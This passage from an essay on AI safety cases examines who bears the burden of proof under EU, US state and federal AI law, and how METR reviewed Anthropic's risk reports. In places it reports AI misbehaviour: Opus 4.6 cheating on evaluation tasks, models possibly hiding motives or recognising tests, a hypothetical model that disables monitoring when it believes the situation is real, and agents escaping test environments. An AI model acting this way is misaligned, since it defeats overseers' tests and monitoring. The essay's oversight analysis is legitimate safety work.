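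It is still unclear where these probabilities should come from. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different assigned professions. For seven of the eight defeaters in the cyber template, the panel estimated a 62% to 73% chance that the objection was right. For the other, that a model might scheme and resist retraining, it estimated 19%. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes. The panel had done well on 100 forecasting questions about public events, but that is a different task from judging a safety argument.

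The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used verbal grades instead of publishing numerical estimates, because they found the inputs too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. These grades are probably more useful to an overseer than a single percentage, because they show which step needs better evidence.

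### Are safety cases just persuasive paperwork?

In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

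Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on accidents, has criticised safety cases for giving false assurance. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Even an honest AI developer might choose a test that its model is likely to fail, then take the failure as proof that the model lacks the ability being tested. Leveson proposes having people try to show that the system is unsafe.

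Many supporters of safety cases agree. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that people inside the company who didn't work on the case review it first, followed by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't strongly motivated to confirm that the system was safe. They compare the case's writers and reviewers to a defence lawyer and a prosecutor, whose opposite biases roughly cancel out.

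But a court also has a judge, and both sides can see the evidence. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little help from the company. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had considered it when deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had produced it only as research. Outside critics can correct a developer's bias only if they have enough access and time, and if someone other than the developer decides whether it has answered their criticisms.

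Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law, object that most AI safety cases begin too late. Engineers judge whether an aircraft engine is safe from the decisions they made throughout its design as well as from its test results. AI developers usually train a model first and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start earlier, for example by considering whether to remove information about dangerous weapons from the training data. This is good advice, but AI developers know much less about which decisions make a model safe than engine designers know about engines.

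The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases is bad for a company's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defence of safety cases done well, but Greenblatt could still be right about how companies under pressure would use them. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective.

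AI makes the paperwork problem worse, because a model can produce a long, plausible safety case that nobody at the company understands. Writing a good case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose testing the person who makes the decision. That person would have to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

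The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI model to write code for its robots, but they haven't yet used the tests on real decision-makers. In the exercise, the company needed a safety case for the model as a component of its own product, but leading developers don't currently supply these to customers.

### Would the requirement amount to a ban?

If overseers demanded 95% confidence from the seven-step calculation, they would reject almost every safety case that anyone could write today. A risk assessment can have the same effect. Feakins and colleagues note that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the possible harm is the end of humanity, even a negligible probability seems to produce an infinite risk. No developer could show that such a risk was acceptable.

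British safety regulation avoids this by asking companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This principle allows approval without certainty, but it works poorly for a dangerous AI model that nobody yet knows how to make safer, because the developer could truthfully say that it had done everything practicable. The principle therefore needs an upper limit on risk, above which the developer may not go ahead however much it has done to reduce the risk.

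A developer can also make a narrower claim. If it can't show that a model is safe for anyone to use for any purpose, it may still be able to show that a few hundred vetted engineers can use it safely for six months. The requirement effectively bans a model only if nobody can show that it is safe even under conditions like those.

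## What must each side prove under AI law?

The kind of law that applies determines whether anyone has to accept a developer's safety case before release. A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so the applicant has to justify the permission. Under an enforcement rule, the authority has to justify intervening, because the activity is allowed until it does. Nuclear power is regulated mostly through licensing. AI law in the European Union and the United States relies mostly on enforcement, although parts of it make the developer prove particular points.

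### Licensing and enforcement

Under section 556(d) of the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. In a formal hearing, this puts the burden on an applicant who wants a licence and on an agency that wants to fine someone, because each is the proponent of the order it seeks. The Supreme Court relied on this provision to strike down the rule that favoured coal miners claiming disability benefits when the evidence was evenly balanced.

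The agencies' own rules follow this pattern. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearings, the applicant or the proponent of an order carries the burden of proof unless the presiding officer decides otherwise (NRC, *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*). In aviation penalty cases, the agency carries it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Sec. 13.224 Burden of proof*). The accused has to prove only an affirmative defence, meaning a reason to escape liability even if the agency's allegations are true.

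The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens before a dispute is settled. A reactor stays off while its owner applies for a licence, but an airline normally keeps flying while the regulator builds a penalty case. An authority that can only enforce may therefore prove its case after the harm has occurred.

Legislators can still move part of the burden in an enforcement case. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets duties that employers must meet "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, section 40 makes it "for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975, an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution instead. The minister, Harold Walker, refused in a written answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*). He said that defendants would already have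 considered what was practicable, because their statutory duty required it.

Walker's argument would apply well to AI. A law could let companies release models without permission but make them prove, if something went wrong, that they had taken every reasonable precaution. This would give them a strong reason to keep good records. But prosecutors can use such a rule only after somebody has been exposed to the danger, which is a serious weakness if the first failure could be catastrophic.

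### Which models the EU treats as risky

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. In the Act, the developer is usually the "provider".

The European Commission publishes the Act online, in a version updated to 27 July 2026. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and by the number of word fragments it trained on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion word fragments, that gives

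6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the threshold.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, it may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If it fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the classification stands, so the provider loses if the evidence is inconclusive. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. For example, a company that wasted most of its computing power might show that its model performs no better than much smaller ones.

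The presumption doesn't apply to a model below the threshold. The Commission can still designate the model as risky, but it must use the criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the designation stands in the meantime.

A provider that loses this argument can still release its model but must follow more rules. This makes a crude measure like training compute easier to defend, because wrongly applying those rules only adds some testing and paperwork for the company. The opposite mistake could be worse, since a dangerous model might fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. According to the Commission's page on *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the threshold is under review.

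### What the provider must justify

*Article 55* sets out the main duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the article with the Act's definitions.

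The provider must be able to show that it has done these things. It can rely on an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows that standard will be presumed to comply on the points the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and, by the code's own terms, isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework setting out which systemic risks they will accept and why. Before putting a model on the market, they must identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the companies must add protections and repeat these steps.

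They also have to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify in detail why they consider the risks acceptable, describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they decided to go ahead.

This comes close to requiring a safety case, but the AI Office doesn't have to be convinced by it before the company releases the model. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release and then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. The Office could therefore have only about a week to review a new framework before release.

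The company also chooses its own limit on acceptable risk, but must justify it to the Office. A lax limit with a plausible justification would be hard to challenge in a week. The Code mentions the precautionary principle for cases where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment, but the only resulting guidance is that companies should consider trends in AI use and development when they identify risks. The Code contains no instruction to hold a model back when the evidence is inconclusive.

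The Code is stricter about methods. Companies will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A company therefore has to meet a very high standard of proof if it wants to save money on testing, but not if it runs the best available tests and gets an ambiguous result.

### What the Commission must show

Suppose the company in the electricity case trained its own general-purpose model, far above the threshold, and sells it in the EU. The company assessed the risk, judged it acceptable because of the 400 clean tests, and released the model, but the AI Office has doubts.

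The Office can start by asking for the transcripts. Under Article 91, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, but it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may cover everything the company's employees can see, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would record the tests, which would make it harder for the company to learn what the testers had asked and train the model to pass.

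To ask for new protections under *Article 93*, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. That standard is well short of proof that the model will cause a disaster. In the electricity case, a remark about a simulated network might not be enough by itself. An experiment would probably be enough if it showed that the model left monitoring on when it suspected a simulation but switched it off when convinced the network was real.

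Oddly, the wording doesn't separately require serious concern for stronger measures. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. It would probably still want good reasons for a recall.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one of these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply before imposing a fine. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

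The fines also apply to companies that withhold information or supply misleading answers, which partly solves the problem of developers staying silent about bad results. In Milgrom's theory, the overseer would assume the worst about a missing test, but none of these articles requires the Commission to do that. The Commission can punish the company for hiding the result, but may still have to find out for itself whether the model is dangerous.

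The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks well founded at first sight. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

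This is the closest the EU's rules for these models come to "hold unless shown safe", but the Commission still has to make the first case, and showing that a company broke the rules is different from showing that its model is dangerous. The Commission could perhaps argue that the electricity company broke Article 55 by ignoring the remarks in its own transcripts. A company that followed every procedure but was wrong about its model would be harder to stop this way. The company might also argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators never granted, since Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped their test environments may show how far it is willing to use its powers.

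The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the burdens described above unchanged. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus delayed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems until 2027 and 2028. The Act classes systems as high-risk based on their use, and they can include safety components in the electricity supply, so the delay could matter to the company in the example. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems when the same provider makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office therefore has less need to argue with national authorities about who should act.

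### Duties to publish in California and New York

California came closest to making developers prove safety in the February 2024 first draft of a bill called SB 1047. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to either determine that it could reasonably rule out hazardous abilities or follow a long list of precautions. The softer version that legislators passed that summer required developers to test their models, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and it banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. But no official had to approve a release, and the state's attorney general would have had to sue over violations.

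Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and mostly requires developers to publish information. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

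A duty to publish is different from a duty to demonstrate safety. If the electricity company told Californians that its tests had raised no concerns but omitted the remarks in the transcripts, it might be making a misleading statement. If it published the remarks, explained that it considered the risk acceptable under its framework and released the model, it would probably have complied. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't set a maximum risk for every framework.

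The developer has something like a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. It must publish, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that its claims are true. Publishing still gives people who doubt those claims something to object to.

SB 53 is much stricter about how companies treat employees who raise concerns. If a protected employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An engineer at the electricity company could therefore find it easier to win a case about being fired than to stop the release.

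New York took a similar path. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows California's approach. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states may lose some of this authority under a bipartisan draft in Congress, described by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

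### Federal testing in the United States

The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is very different from an "FDA for AI" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Some officials in his administration had used that comparison to describe its plans for overseeing advanced models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

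The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order also states that its section on releases doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

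Under this arrangement, nobody has to prove anything before a release. The government might find something alarming and persuade a company to wait, but the order gives it no new power to require a delay. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The administration finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework still hadn't been published.

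Senators were negotiating a stronger measure that month that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Negotiators also wanted federal power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

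The wording of such a law would affect both what must be proved and who must prove it. A developer can prove that it took reasonable precautions without proving that its model is safe. If the statute lets the secretary block "unsafe" models but doesn't assign the burden of proof, section 556(d) would put it on the government in any formal hearing, because the government would be the proponent of the blocking order. Congress could avoid this by requiring the developer to show before release that its precautions are adequate. Section 556(d) makes an exception only for statutes, so on a plain reading the department couldn't later shift the burden to developers by regulation.

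Who sets the standard is also in dispute. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

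### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Who must show what | Standard of proof | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing | Application for a licence | Applicant: that it qualifies | More likely than not | No licence |
| British workplace safety, section 40 | Prosecution for failing to do what was reasonably practicable | Prosecutor: that people were exposed to a risk. Accused: that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable | Prosecutor: beyond reasonable doubt. Accused: more likely than not | Acquittal if the prosecutor fails; conviction if only the accused fails |
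| EU classification | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Provider: that the model presents no systemic risk | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | Extra duties apply, but release can go ahead |
| EU safety duties | Classification as a systemic risk | Provider: that it has assessed and mitigated the risks | The Code, a harmonised standard or an adequate alternative | No automatic ban; the Commission can investigate |
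| EU request for mitigation | Evaluation by the Commission | Commission: that there is a systemic risk to address | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Model stays on the market unchanged |
| EU interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage | Commission: that the provider seems to have broken the Act | Prima facie finding | Model stays on the market |
| EU fines | Suspected infringement | Commission: that the provider acted intentionally or negligently | A finding that can survive court review | No fine |
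| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Attorney general: lack of reasonable care or an unreasonable risk | More likely than not | Release can go ahead |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer: publishes its framework and assessments. Attorney general: that it broke the law | More likely than not | Release can go ahead |
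| New York's amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Much as in California | More likely than not | Release can go ahead |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developer volunteers | Nobody has to show anything | None | Release can go ahead |

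## What has happened when AI developers and their reviewers disagreed?

The law rarely requires developers to prove anything before they release a model, so AI companies have mostly settled doubts about their models under rules they wrote themselves. Some of those rules cover what the company must do when it can't tell whether a model is dangerous.

### Stronger safeguards when the answer is unknown

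In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to release a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had put in place stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic couldn't yet show that Opus 4 was far enough away, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections.

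No outside reviewer had objected. Anthropic was uncertain about its own model, and its rule said what to do about that.

The protections included classifiers (separate AI systems that block a narrow range of dangerous requests and answers) and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. They were ready in time because Anthropic had begun work on them early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started early even though its previous model hadn't needed them.

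This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the default outcome is much milder than holding the model back. If the worry about Opus 4 was mistaken, Anthropic used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. Waiting for clear test results could have cost it months of sales. A company is more likely to follow a cautious rule when the rule does little harm to its business.

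But the rule only helps if the safeguards work. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

OpenAI has used a similar rule. Its Preparedness Framework calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025, OpenAI said in its system card for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this. It treated the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level. In February 2026, it did the same for the hacking capability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

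Under the April 2025 version of that framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

A company that writes its own rule can also change it. About a week before Anthropic applied ASL-3, it narrowed the standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes the company for releasing Opus 4 without having published a definition of the next level, ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that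 the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. That answers the charge of breaking the current rules, but people who had relied on the original promise had good reason to be annoyed.

### From safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic had another threshold for models that could automate AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to write an affirmative case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not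 the model had crossed the threshold.

Doubt again triggered a stronger duty, but the duty was to make an argument, which a company can do when the model is already on sale.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The person who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would pause on its own under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The author was also glad to drop some old requirements that seemed to distort the company's safety work. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, but noted that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

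Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, moves the safety levels to an appendix of notes. Its main instrument is now the Risk Report, and one section covers how outsiders review these reports. Whether anyone outside the company can challenge its conclusions therefore matters more now than which safeguards a doubt triggers automatically.

### METR's first review

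METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed developers' safety claims more often than any other outside group. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

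METR agreed with the conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine listed ways that sabotage might lead to disaster. But it doubted part of the reasoning, because hiding a bad motive may be simple enough that a model might learn to do it without ever writing the motive down, especially if training had penalised it for writing such things.

Only Anthropic could say whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

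This is the best example in these reviews of a reviewer's doubt proving useful. METR asked the developer to support an assumption, and the support turned out to be weaker than the developer had thought. METR didn't have to show that Opus 4 was hiding anything. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have asked the question.

Over several drafts, METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but completed only one interview before it published. It found no substantial inconsistency.

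None of this could have affected the release of Opus 4, because the official review began on 20 August, about three months after customers started using the model.

### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. It covered Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic again claimed a very low but not negligible risk. METR had two major objections.

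The first was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might mean little if the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and ways of looking for cheating. METR didn't think the cheating proved that the model had dangerous goals, but tests that missed it might also have missed something worse. One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment. METR marked its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain".

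The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to decide that Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold. The report said that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But three had first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

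METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on the five people who gave the unwelcome answer. They may have misread the question, but questioning only them was a poor way to find out. The company could have questioned the other 11 just as closely. Even a genuine result of zero out of 16 would be weak evidence. By the formula for clean records, it is compatible with up to 17% of staff holding the opposite view, and that assumes the 16 were a random sample.

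METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It weighed the evidence as a whole rather than requiring every step of the argument to hold. For example, it accepted that even if the model had bad goals, its limits would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring.

In the summary it published in March, METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are fair evidence that the model had no dramatic unexpected abilities, but weaker evidence about whether it might wait for a good opportunity to cause harm, just as safe shuttle landings were weak evidence that foam strikes were harmless. This evidence was available only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished, so a reviewer asked for an opinion before release would not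 have had it.

After Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's review, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of about 10%.

### Right conclusion, inadequate proof

In May 2026 METR reviewed another document about the same model, the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. METR (2026) answered, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

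The staff survey was again a large part of the problem. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

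The developer failed to prove its claim, the reviewer found the missing evidence, and the two agreed on the result. That is a good outcome for someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But the developer faced little consequence for failing to prove its claim. A company that knows its reviewer will supply missing evidence has less reason to provide it, and the reviewer may not have that evidence next time.

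The review also lagged behind model development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the findings didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

When METR tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. METR (2026) concluded that these tasks couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and partly because of information from Anthropic. METR may well have been right, but its tests alone no longer ruled out the danger.

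### A threshold that nobody could place

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, led to a disagreement much closer to the invented electricity case, because both sides had read the same private evidence and it was ambiguous. The company's policy defines its research threshold as AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take one year.

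Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private report, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

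In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure here. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate assessment of Anthropic's progress in October, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. When the best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic could not show that it was clearly below two, and METR could not show that Anthropic was above two, so whichever had the burden would fail. The 2025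 wording required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, and 1.97 would not have been.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion calls for some caution because METR compared recent progress with a different period from the one in Anthropic's definition, and attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 70% of the extra speed, for example, it would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, and the rest would have come from things like more computing power.

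Anthropic had the authority to decide whether it had crossed its own threshold, but an early warning loses much of its purpose if a company waits for proof before giving it. Such a warning is supposed to come before the danger, so METR could consistently believe that the warning was due and that the risk was still low.

### What METR may see and what it can stop

METR's access has varied a great deal from one review to the next, and so has Anthropic's control over what it publishes:

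| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Checked it for confidential information; made no changes |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor objection |
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit; METR approved the final wording |
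| August Risk Report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report only | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's power to edit a review matters even if the company rarely uses it, because a reviewer who hopes for access next year may soften a criticism without being asked. METR has been open about the terms, however. It disclosed that its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the summary (METR, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check.

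In October, Anthropic announced a better arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, that METR will publish its results, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR had deep access for its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered most to those conclusions, to keep it from helping other AI developers. That reason is legitimate, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger the evidence was meant to show. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much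 of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access would help more than a longer public summary.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

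Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it has never had the power to stop a release. Its objections have still changed Anthropic's documents several times and exposed at least one wrong answer. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to defend after its May and November reviews, in which it said publicly that one report was inadequate and that another might have missed a threshold.

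Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request outside reviews, and it is somewhat harder for managers to ignore. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one when the August report came out, and thinks it should at least do so next time. METR's reviews of that report therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to have them.

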